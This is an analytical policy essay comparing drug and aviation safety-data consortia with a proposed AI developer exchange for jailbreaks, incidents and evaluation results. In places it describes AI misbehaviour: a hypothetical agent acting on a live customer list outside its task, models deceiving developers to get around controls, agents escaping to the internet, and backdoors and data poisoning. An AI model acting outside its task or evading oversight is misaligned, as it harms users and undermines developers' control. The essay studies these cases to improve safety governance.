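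By 2013 some people in medical research thought there were too many consortia. FasterCures' *Consortia-pedia* (2013) reported "consortia fatigue" and confusion about what members gained. *Models and methods*, a more recent review, drew on interviews with six leaders of European drug research projects. The weaknesses it lists include the lack of any mechanism to keep projects going and the need for central management of databases. eTOX avoided the first problem because eTRANSAFE took over its studies.

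The closest statistical evidence is about clinical trials rather than data pools. *Public-private partnerships influencing the initiation and duration of clinical trials* compares partnerships that test treatments for neglected tropical diseases. Company-led partnerships seemed more likely to end trials early than those led by public bodies. Practical and scientific problems were the most common reasons for stopping trials, ahead of funding and politics. This suggests that company-led work may be more fragile, but a trial can also stop early because the drug does not work, which is a useful result.

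It is hard to tell which conditions help exchanges last when there are few failures to compare. Suppose rivals start 40 pools, 30 of them with a custodian. Six of those 30 survive, as do two of the ten without a custodian. Someone who studies only the eight survivors will notice that six had a custodian and may conclude that custodians help. But the survival rate was 20% in both groups, so the custodian made no difference.

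Asking whether any pool succeeded without a given condition avoids part of this problem. One success without a data standard shows that a standard is not essential. But this method cannot show that a condition makes success more likely, because failed pools may have had it too. Even separable data, which every successful case had, may also be common among the failures. Self-driving cars are only one counterexample, and we know the reasons for it because researchers happened to interview insiders.

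Small pools can also drop out of public reports without anyone announcing a failure. MITRE describes a project that collected data from three children's hospitals in 2015 to predict which patients would get worse. The project then turned to other research using similar data, and did not report whether more hospitals had joined.

### Who measured the benefits

Most claims about the value of consortia come from people who run them. Laverty and Meulien (2019), in *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, praise the partnership behind eTOX for delivering "radical collaboration", and both were senior managers of that partnership. Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013), who wrote *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, worked for the same partnership, C-Path and the US government's partnership programme. *Models and methods* includes criticism, but its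 last author had helped to design, advise or review all the projects it covers. Insiders know details that outsiders can't see, but they have little reason to look for evidence that a project wasted its members' money.

The figures from these exchanges often count activity rather than improvements in safety. ASIAS says it has completed well over 150 studies, which led to 24 voluntary safety measures and three FAA alerts to operators. That is at most about one safety measure for every six studies, which is not necessarily bad, since a study that finds no danger can also be useful. But these counts do not measure how much safer flying became. The programme's own history lists four such alerts rather than three, so even the number of alerts is uncertain.

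HESI, a non-profit that coordinates research by companies, universities and governments, tested laboratory methods for predicting whether a drug would cause a dangerous heart rhythm. According to *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, HESI's data supported an international guideline, and unexpected cases from approved drugs have largely disappeared since then. But regulators adopted a separate guideline on heart tests in human trials at about the same time, so the decline cannot be credited to the laboratory work alone.

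The PARTS figures are more reliable because police, not the carmakers, recorded the crashes. However, the halving of rear-end crashes reflects the benefit of automatic braking, not of the data pool, since many of those cars had the brakes before the carmakers shared any data. To measure what the pool added, researchers would have to find out which designs or rules changed because of its results, and how many crashes those changes prevented.

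## How frontier AI competition differs from drugs and airlines

The Frontier Model Forum began its exchange with six companies, about as many as the older consortia had at first. Drug Discovery Online (2006) reported that five large drug companies formed the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which tested the kidney markers. ASIAS began with somewhere between four and 11 airlines. But the Forum meets fewer of the conditions that might explain why those two lasted:

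| Condition | Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | ASIAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a regulator | FDA acceptance of jointly tested markers | FAA money, and lighter penalties for staff who report | None |
| Custodian | C-Path coordinates, but companies analyse their own data | MITRE holds and analyses the data | The Forum runs the exchange, but has not said whether it holds the data |
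| Safety data separable from commercial secrets | Yes, for well-known poisons | Yes, once MITRE removes names | Often for jailbreaks, rarely for the abilities of an unreleased model |
| Protection from punishment | Little need for it | Limits on use, and records that stay out of the FAA's hands | Nine permitted uses, with no published penalty for breaking them |
| Data standard | Shared grades for tissue damage | A common vocabulary | A draft scale for jailbreaks |
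| Harm to the whole industry's reputation | Weak motive | Strong motive | Probably stronger since the July 2026 breach |

The Forum is also less independent than the other two coordinating bodies. C-Path, a non-profit, runs the drug consortium with advice from the FDA, and the ASIAS board included government and labour as well as airlines. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its board has six members, one from each member company, and most of them work on policy or public affairs. Nobody on the board represents users, governments or other developers, who might question why the companies were sharing so little.

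Money is a smaller problem, though the Forum's exchange probably runs on much less than eTOX, which had about €2.7 million a year for a single pool. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year and spent no more than 61% of its budget on programmes, which also cover biology, cybersecurity and safety policies. But sending a few hundred warnings costs less than copying thousands of paper reports.

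It may be fairer to compare a new exchange with ASIAS in its early years than with ASIAS today. According to ASIAS's *History*, airlines could not compare themselves with the industry average until 2010 and did not agree to let analysts merge their records until 2015. The Flight Safety Foundation traces business operators' willingness to join in 2015 to groundwork laid about 15 years earlier. However, ASIAS finished its first study in 2008, and CAST adopted remedies based on it in 2009. By the age of two, which the Forum's agreement will reach in March 2027, ASIAS had a specific hazard and a remedy to show outsiders.

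### When the danger is also the selling point

A drug company that reports liver damage in 3 of 10 rats reveals nothing about whether the drug cures anything, what it will cost or when it will go on sale. An AI developer that reports that its next model can break into well-defended networks also tells its rivals that the model is unusually good at working with software. Customers pay for that skill, so the same test measures both the hazard and the quality of the product. The Frontier Model Forum described capabilities and hazards almost interchangeably in its 2025 announcement. It first said that members would share information about "capability advances" and later called the same category "capabilities of concern".

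Drug data can also give away secrets, and companies withheld most of their early eTRANSAFE studies from one another for fear of this. But they could still pool data on old toxic compounds and untreated animals. An AI developer has no equivalent way to report a dangerous new ability, because the report would be of little use without describing that ability.

The developer can still reveal less by sharing a threshold instead of its exact score. Suppose its unreleased model completes 18 of 20 hacking tasks and the best model on sale completes nine. If it shares the score, its rivals learn how far behind they are. If a custodian announces only that a member's model has completed at least 12, the rivals know to check their own models but can't tell how large the lead is. They also learn that 12 is achievable, which may encourage them if they had thought it was out of reach.

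AI companies can also share a test and keep their scores private. Drug companies did something similar when they pooled testing methods while competing over the drugs themselves. Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006) reported that members could patent testing methods they developed together but had to let the other members use them. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founding members and several philanthropies pay for, supported a shared test with 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, and a company can run it on its own model without telling anyone the result.

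In March 2025 the Forum published a preliminary scheme that sorts biological safety test results into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those a company should keep private.

### What a short lead is worth

Drug companies also race one another, often to be first with a patent. But a patent keeps rivals from selling a compound for years, even after its formula is public. An AI developer has much less protection for its model's abilities when others can reproduce them by training a similar model, so it depends more on secrecy and speed. Felstead fears that this kind of competition will push companies to release models before their safeguards are ready.

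The two-firm example shows how a race affects sharing. When both firms shared, each came out 1 ahead before any market loss. For a warning about a new ability, that loss is roughly the value of a month's lead multiplied by the number of months of lead the sender gives up. Suppose each warning helps a rival catch up by a week, or a quarter of a month:

| Value of a month's lead | Market loss from one week | Each firm's payoff if both share |
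|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | −1 |

Firms that value a lead highly are better off withholding a safety warning that other firms would gain from sharing. But sharing a jailbreak gives away almost none of the lead, because knowing how to break a model is little help in building a better one. Competition therefore does little to discourage firms from sharing jailbreaks.

The gain from sharing could also be larger than 3. If a careless release by one company would bring lawsuits or strict new rules for all of them, each company has a reason to help its rivals avoid one. Felstead hopes cooperation will give every company a stake in the others' safety. This hope is more realistic than it was in 2025, because the Hugging Face breach led to a federal investigation of several developers.

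Even so, the high value developers place on a lead is the only difference that can prevent voluntary sharing by itself, and it does so for detailed results on unreleased models. This obstacle largely disappears once a model is on sale and rivals can test it themselves, but by then a warning is much less useful. A legal duty to share, or a rule that all developers must disclose at the same time, could change their incentives. The other differences mostly affect how developers would have to share.

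### Hiding the source in a group of six

In a pool of 46 airlines, MITRE's latest count, an outsider who guesses at random which one supplied an anonymous record has about a 2% chance of being right. With six AI developers, the chance is 17%, or 20% for another member, which can rule itself out. If only two developers run the kind of system described in the record, an outsider has a 50% chance, and the other developer knows which one supplied it.

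Details in a record further narrow down which company it came from. Suppose each detail, such as a type of aircraft or a region, fits half of the remaining companies. One detail cuts 46 airlines to 23, a second to about 12 and a third to about six. An airline record would therefore have to contain three such details to be as easy to trace as an AI record with none.

These figures overstate how well both groups hide the source of a record, because members don't all contribute equally. If one airline supplied a fifth of the records, anyone who always guessed that airline would be right one time in five. If one developer supplied half of the jailbreaks, always guessing that developer would be right half the time.

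Averages also protect individual figures less in a small group. Given an average for six developers, each one can use its own figure to work out the average for the other five. The withdrawn US guidance on health-care surveys required at least five contributors, a minimum the Forum could meet only if nearly all its members took part.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, is more optimistic. It calls anonymising and combining incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem" and cites NASA's reporting system as an example. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, and a pool of reports from the many businesses that use AI agents could similarly hide a hospital or a bank. But a report that describes how an agent behaved might still identify its developer, because there are few developers. The paper proposes that insurers lead such a pool, but acknowledges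 that they have tended to withhold data that might help them set prices better than their competitors.

Anonymity isn't essential, however. Merck and Novartis each knew which kidney results the other had supplied. In a group of six, it may be more practical to let members know the source and punish anyone who misuses the information. It is also easier to notice a member that never contributes when the group is small. Without anonymity, sharing depends more on the rules about use, and the Forum has not published any way of enforcing its own.

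### Results without a common unit

ASIAS lists 22 data sets, and many of them, such as aircraft position signals and airport weather reports, have the same format for every airline. Analysts can count terrain warnings per 1,000 landings because everyone agrees on what a landing is. AI developers have no similar agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is.

Suppose two companies test the same model with the same 500 harmful requests, and each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards. The first company tries each request once and reports a success rate of 2%. The second tries each request up to ten times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, it reports 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. A reader comparing the figures might conclude that the second company's model was nine times as easy to break.

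Developers also disagree about what to measure. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this question more contested for AI than for clinical trials or aircraft. Even basic terms can be ambiguous. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that "AI security" can mean protecting a model from hackers or protecting a country from the effects of AI. They consider an agreed list of incident types necessary for almost all other work on sharing.

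eTOX began without a common vocabulary, so the lack of one does not rule out a pool. Its staff did have an easier task in one respect, because two names for the same liver change could be matched, whereas two AI tests may measure different things. On the other hand, nobody could repeat eTOX's old animal studies under a new protocol. Developers can rerun an agreed test on any model they have kept, although long tests of agents can be expensive. They could therefore create comparable data faster than the drug companies did, once they agreed on the test.

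### Findings that expire within months

A drug that damages rat kidneys today will still do so in ten years, and researchers still use the markers that the FDA accepted in 2018. Gekker and colleagues expect some AI vulnerabilities to become irrelevant within months as developers replace their models. PSA, the airline involved in the Washington collision, received ASIAS figures that were three to six months old. If a jailbreak mattered for six months, a similar delay would use up at least half of that time.

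Cybersecurity firms already share threat data quickly, which is the best reply to this objection. In finance, energy and health care, companies exchange warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Agreed formats let one company's computers send the signs of an attack directly to another's. Gekker and colleagues recommend a similar centre for AI that prioritizes early warnings over complete reports. They consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information sharing as the second most important way to improve AI security. Some of the team work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and discloses that it could profit from several of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

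The cybersecurity example fits warnings about intruders and jailbreaks best. The victim of an attack can share the attacker's internet address immediately because it reveals nothing about the victim's next product. But a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model would want to consult its lawyers and managers first, and faster computers wouldn't shorten that step much.

Rapid change also makes some information less sensitive. The results that OpenAI and Anthropic published about each other's models were partly out of date within weeks, which probably made them easier to release. Lessons about procedure stay useful longer. Trajectory's agents reached the live internet more than two months after Anthropic had disclosed a similar failure, so sharing such lessons would have some value even if it happened slowly.

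### No regulator to reward joint work

The drug companies got a decision from the FDA that a marker was acceptable, which none of them could have got alone. No US agency offers AI developers an equivalent, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without federal oversight. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some company representatives hope for a relationship with the government later.

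Without an outside reward, sharing depends on companies' own promises, which are often vague. One developer says in its safety framework that it follows new developments partly through "engagement with peer companies". Stelling and colleagues scored the framework 25% on sharing information with peers and governments, because it did not specify what the company would share or when.

The EU could offer such a reward. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave and colleagues note. If European officials accepted a test that several developers had validated together, each developer would not have to defend its own. This would be similar to what the FDA did for kidney markers, with the same drawback that companies outside the group would also benefit.

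Sharing is weaker without a regulator's reward, but it can still happen. eTOX's members pooled thousands of studies without one because they wanted to use the archive themselves. An AI developer that receives a useful jailbreak can repair its model the same day, so developers benefit directly from exchanging at least some kinds of information.

### Hostile users

A leaked collection of jailbreaks can be used directly to attack AI models, whereas an airline's rate of unstable approaches is no help in attacking an aircraft, and a leaked rat study mainly embarrasses the company that owns it. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise treating the sharing system as a valuable target for attackers, since a break-in could leave everyone less safe than if nobody had shared.

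Sharing can be worthwhile even when it risks a leak. If there is a 10% chance that any of five recipients leaks a warning, the leak would have to do more than ten times as much harm as the warning prevents for silence to be the better choice. Most leaked jailbreaks probably wouldn't do nearly that much harm, because attackers may discover them anyway and a leak matters little once every recipient has fixed its model. A leaked method that helps someone make a biological weapon might, because no company can undo the leak.

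Drug and airline pools had to protect their members' secrets, but an AI exchange must also protect the public from the harmful material it holds. The custodian can reduce the danger by controlling who sees the most harmful material. The AI Safety Fund also paid for a collection of about 1,000 prompts related to bacterial weapons. The Forum said in its annual report that the collection would be published only after a review of whether that was safe.

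Attackers also adapt to defenses. The FAA was dealing with a fixed hazard when it changed altitudes near a ridge in California, but when developers block a jailbreak, users who want the forbidden answer try another wording. An AI exchange therefore has to keep finding new problems just to maintain the same level of safety, and its members can't measure success by how many old ones they have solved.

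### Developers outside the Forum

If six of ten airlines with equal traffic fix a dangerous fault that all ten share, accidents from that fault should fall by about 60%. If six of ten AI developers fix a weakness that all ten of their equally capable models share, an attacker who can choose any of the models can switch to one of the other four and may do as much damage as before. In practice, the four unrepaired models may be less capable or harder to obtain, so the repair would still help somewhat. But a safety data exchange among AI developers gains much more from including the last few companies than one among airlines does.

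The Forum's admission rules make this harder. A member must have the expertise and resources to develop or run frontier models, a record of safe practice and a clear intention to contribute. A new company with a powerful model and poor safeguards would fail the safety requirement, although it might need the warnings most. ASIAS is free and, according to its recruitment page, requires only that an organisation be willing to share data and work with the others. It grew from seven participants in 2007 to more than 275 of all kinds in 2025. The Forum has more reason than ASIAS to be selective, because an untrustworthy member could leak a jailbreak.

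Even the current members disagree about how far to cooperate. While Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their standards body, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta has nonetheless signed the Forum's sharing agreement, so it is evidently willing to accept warnings from its rivals while opposing shared standards.

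Chinese developers are the hardest to include in safety data sharing. Three Forum members have used it to share evidence that Chinese firms were copying their models, and they would be unlikely to send those same firms a working jailbreak. US export controls may also restrict what they can send. Members could instead publish a defence after repairing their own models, much as the FAA sends safety alerts to every operator. That would help Chinese companies that run their models on their own servers. But many also release models for anyone to download. A published defence would protect only the next version of those models, because the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

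## Which kinds of AI safety information could be pooled

A developer can warn rivals about a jailbreak without giving much away, but describing the abilities of an unreleased model would reveal more. Most other safety information falls between these two. The table sorts six kinds by what rivals would learn about the sender and what they could do with the information. The ratings are rough and exclude the harm from a leak, which is greatest for jailbreaks and anything related to weapons.

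| Kind of information | What it reveals about the sender | Use to other developers | Closest drug or airline arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack patterns against safeguards | Little | High, but often only for months | Kidney tests on well-known poisons |
| Incidents and near misses | Little to moderate, once a custodian removes names | High | Airline staff reports in ASIAS |
| Evaluation methods and test sets | Little for the questions, more for ways of drawing out a model's best performance | High | The kidney group's shared way of grading damage |
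| Measured failure rates | Moderate | Moderate | Comparison with the industry average in ASIAS |
| Training methods that improve safety | Much | High | Remedies that CAST circulates to airlines |
| Results on dangerous abilities | Much before release, little afterwards | High before release | Studies that drug companies gave to Lhasa but would not share |

### Where each comparison breaks down

Merck and Novartis could report freely that cisplatin harms kidneys because toxicologists already knew it. A new jailbreak is not common knowledge, and a careless report of one can expose the sender's defences. If a developer writes that the attack got past its first filter but not its second, rivals learn how it arranges its safeguards. The developer can avoid this by sending only the attack, which each recipient can try on its own model.

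Unlike pilots, AI agents don't report their own mistakes, so somebody else has to notice them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered service incidents in general, not agent misbehavior, but it suggests that a pool would miss many events. Developers have an advantage over airlines in that they can put the same agent back in the same situation hundreds of times.

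A shared test has a weakness that the rat kidney study did not, because a model may have seen the questions during training. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a 200-question test without having seen them. If 40 of the questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score (40 + 80)/200, or 60%, instead of 50%. A pool would therefore have to keep some questions secret from the companies whose models it tests.

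Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, since a weak attempt could miss a dangerous ability. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn that these methods can also improve products (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which is useful in testing but also made models better at many ordinary tasks. Companies could share their test questions and keep such methods private, but a company with poor methods would then underestimate what its own model can do.

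Airlines can compare their rates of unstable approaches because passengers never see the figures and would struggle to interpret them. A business choosing between two AI agents would care how often each one deletes the wrong file, so a developer could lose sales if its failure rate leaked. To limit this risk, a custodian could tell each developer only whether its rate was in the better or worse half of the group. That would prompt the weaker firms to look for a cause, but it would not show them how far behind they were.

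Training methods are harder to share than the remedies CAST circulates. A higher minimum altitude near a ridge does not help an airline sell tickets, whereas a method that makes a model safer often makes it a better product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can improve both safety and performance. Developers might be readier to share safety methods that failed, much as the PredTox companies used drugs they had abandoned, but even this would save rivals the cost of trying those methods themselves.

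A toxicity study that a drug company shares through Lhasa is still useful years later, but the results of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities need to be shared before the model goes on sale. They should go to an organization that can act on them before then and doesn't compete with the developer.

### A record of one near miss

Near misses are the hardest kind of information to judge in the abstract because so much depends on what the record contains. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent. Staff ask it to remove duplicate entries from a copy of a shop's customer list. In 3 of 400 runs, it instead prepares to delete entries from the live list. An employee who must approve all deletions notices and refuses each time. The developer then narrows the agent's access and repeats the test 400 times without seeing the problem again.

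| Field | Developer's own file | What it would expose | Version for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Agent tried to act on a system outside its task | Nothing | The same |
| Setting | Names of the model and the shop; 14 May | An unreleased model, a customer and a clue to the launch date | Company test with live customer data in reach; second quarter |
| How someone noticed | Employee checking deletions, within 20 minutes | Little | A person, before the action took effect |
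| Severity | No harm; could have deleted 4,200 entries, with a backup two days old | The size of the customer | No harm; could have deleted 1,000 to 10,000 entries, mostly recoverable |
| Frequency | 3 in 400 runs | The model's failure rate | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Why the agent could reach the live list | Full technical account | A weakness that an attacker could use | Left out |
| Agent's written reasoning | Full text | The model's identity and clues to its training | Left out |
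| Remedy | Exact change to the access rules; 400 clean runs | How the company controls its agents | Narrower access; 400 clean runs |

Rivals could still use the shortened record. They could give their own agents a similar job, with both a copy and a live version in reach, and count how often the agents choose the wrong one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a database of failures by AI agents, reports that researchers already use its records to write test scenarios in this way.

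Reporting the frequency as a range makes it harder to tell whether the remedy worked. Anyone with the exact figure can calculate that 400 clean runs would happen only about 5% of the time if nothing had changed (0.9925<sup>400</sup>), so the remedy probably worked. With only the range, that chance could be anywhere from 2% to 67%. A custodian that held the exact count could do the calculation and report that the remedy was probably effective, without publishing the rate.

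If a shared record leaves out the agent's reasoning, a reader also can't tell whether the agent confused the two lists or understood the instruction and ignored it, two faults that need different remedies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident databases usually lack such material because companies contribute voluntarily. Again, a custodian's analyst could read the full text and add a short category to the shared record.

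Most of these fields have precedents. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which compares existing forms for reporting AI incidents, lists how someone discovered the problem as an item a form may include. Sidhu and colleagues' own template lets a reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. But it requires the model's name and version and the reporter's name, because it is designed for reports to an outside body, not to rivals. It also has fields for who suffered harm and the type of harm. These would be blank for a near miss, so a pool would need a field for what could have happened.

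### Four ways to hold the data

The choice of custodian matters because two of the record's fields are useful only if someone trustworthy sees the full version. The table assumes 12 members, the number of developers that had published safety frameworks by 2025.

| Way of holding the data | Who sees the full record | Agreements needed | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange between members | Every recipient | 66, if each pair negotiates its own | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models |
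| Non-profit custodian | The custodian's analysts | 12 | MITRE, Lhasa |
| Government institute | Officials | 12 | NASA's reporting system |
| Analysis on each firm's own servers | Nobody outside the firm | 12 | ASIAS in its early years, MELLODDY |

Direct exchange is the fastest method, so it suits a jailbreak that other companies need to fix the same day. But the recipient always knows who sent the warning, and developers without an agreement receive nothing.

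A non-profit custodian can remove names from what it receives and still ask the sender questions. It needs analysts who understand both machine learning and computer security. Gekker and colleagues say such people are scarce and a few developers hold much of the most important knowledge. MITRE already employed aviation engineers when ASIAS began, but an AI custodian would probably have to recruit from the companies whose secrets it would guard. The Frontier Model Forum has the contacts, but smaller developers might not regard it as neutral.

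A government institute is the best recipient for results on unreleased models, especially results about biological weapons, because it does not sell a competing product. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies would also benefit if national institutes shared information with each other, because companies would not have to answer the same request many times. However, the paper's example of what institutes might share is a company's plan to begin training on 1 September, the sort of fact a company would least like a rival to learn.

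Companies may also fear that an institute will pass evidence to a regulator. Pilots trusted NASA rather than the FAA because NASA could not punish them. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill, would set up a board with similar limits to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not make or enforce rules, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. A victim could presumably still sue using other evidence.

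The US government already runs a related exchange called Gold Eagle, in which companies voluntarily report software flaws that AI models have found. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that three federal bodies manage it. These bodies check the reports, remove duplicates and pass the results to software makers and operators. Gold Eagle covers faults in ordinary software, not the behaviour of AI models, and questions about liability and confidentiality remain. Still, it shows that officials can act as a clearinghouse without a reporting law.

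If each firm keeps its data on its own servers, a custodian might ask how many of last quarter's agent runs included an attempt to act outside the assigned task. This method suits failure rates, but it depends on honest answers. A member of MELLODDY that sent false data would have spoiled a model it wanted to use, whereas an AI developer that undercounts its failures looks safer and loses nothing. Outside auditors would therefore have to check a sample of the logs. Test data can also be kept private from the companies being tested, which could stop them from training on the questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of testing environments that do this.

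No single arrangement suits all six kinds of information. Direct exchange works best for urgent attack patterns, a non-profit for near misses, a government institute for results on unreleased models, and the firms' own servers for failure rates. Dividing the data makes it harder to connect a jailbreak held in one place with a near miss held in another, even if both have the same cause. ASIAS became more useful when its analysts could join different records of the same flight.

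### Proposals for an information-sharing centre

Two 2026 papers propose pooling much of this in an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, like those that banks and hospitals use for cyber threats. Gekker and colleagues would include incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and lessons from responding to them. They consider the Frontier Model Forum a partial step that still has too few participants, too little depth on security and too little regular operational sharing. To discourage companies from using the pool without contributing, they suggest charging membership fees and reserving some benefits for companies that report incidents. That would make the pool contributors-only rather than open, which makes sharing more attractive in the two-firm example.

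Gekker and colleagues say a centre would have to state in advance which information it will not handle, so that safety talks do not drift into product plans. Companies must also be confident that joining will not expose them to disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive harm. As alternatives to a centre, the paper considers forums run by governments, industry groups or a mixture of the two. Its experts ranked information sharing only sixth for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort required and the work already under way.

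*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against hidden backdoors, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that should join, along with four large cloud providers and national security agencies including the NSA and the FBI. According to the paper, existing antitrust protections may not cover warnings about attacks on machine learning, such as data poisoning, so it recommends that the Department of Homeland Security create an explicit safe harbour for them.

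A centre with these members would probably receive many reports of attack patterns but few candid accounts of developers' own agents going wrong, unless a separate body took those accounts first. A developer would probably be glad to tell the FBI about an intruder looking for its model files. It might be much less willing to report that its own agent had broken into another company, because the FBI investigates computer crime.

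### Tiers of sharing between government institutes

Government institutes that test AI models face a similar choice about what to pass on to one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should give to an international network of such bodies. She asks whether sharing an item would cost an institute the trust of AI companies, and whether a leak would help attackers or foreign competitors. She then weighs these risks against the benefits and sorts the information into three tiers:

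| Tier | Examples | When to share |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an incident | By default |
| "Gray area" | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results after a model's release | Case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, companies' trade secrets, reports of break-ins at developers | Not with the whole network, though perhaps with a close ally |

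A test result moves down from the most restricted tier when the model goes on sale, so its tier depends on timing as well as content. Thurnherr's treatment of break-ins looks stricter than the Forum's agreement, which lets members share information about threats. But a list of an intruder's internet addresses is much less sensitive than a full account of how the intruder got in, and Thurnherr accepts that institutes could share less detailed reports.

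She calls the framework provisional. Her categories are broad, and test results may be far more sensitive on some topics than on others. If governments gained the power to demand information, institutes would depend less on companies' goodwill, and the tiers would change. She also warns that institutes that share too much may all adopt the same methods and therefore make the same mistakes, or may find it hard to abandon a plan their partners have copied.

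Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for rival countries. They judged it less risky to cooperate on common protocols, including a shared definition of an AI incident, than on testing methods. Thurnherr co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation, and both rely on judgement rather than evidence from actual exchanges.

### What the first common format would have to define

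Both papers put incident definitions among the easier things to share, but existing definitions conflict. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm, but the OECD's definition and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" do not. AIAAIC, another public collection, counts only events that have become public, which would exclude almost every near miss inside a company. California's law, whose definition New York has adopted, covers one type of event even if it hurts no one. In this type, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

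The customer-list case would count under only the first of these definitions. A format for a pool would therefore have to include near misses and set a threshold for them. One possible threshold is an attempt to act outside the assigned task that would have succeeded if a person or a safeguard had not stopped it.

The format would also have to define a single event. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and one company might count that as one incident while another counts 700. Sidhu and colleagues leave this question open. Recording both the number of events and the number of runs would let analysts count either way and calculate rates. Dates would need definitions too. The European Commission's form has an "end date" field but does not specify whether this means the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

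Firms could pool incident reports before they agree on how to classify the causes. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several ways of classifying incidents can coexist because they answer different questions, but that definitions must eventually agree because they determine who has to report. *The Agent Incident Registry*, however, requires every record to include fields on how the agent failed, marked as missing if the evidence is lacking. A new pool could require a plain description of each failure and classify the descriptions later, as eTOX did with its pathologists' terms.

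Finally, the format would have to state who may see each field. Gekker and colleagues recommend extending the formats that security teams already use for cyber threats instead of creating new ones. That should work for jailbreaks and intruders. The formats will be harder to apply to an agent that misbehaves on its own, because they describe attackers and their methods, and such a case has no attacker.

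The US government may settle some of these questions first. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the White House task force discussed progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. If those standards become compulsory, developers will have to prepare the data anyway, and a pool could reuse it, as drug companies did with SEND. A form meant only for serious incidents would still need extra fields for near misses.
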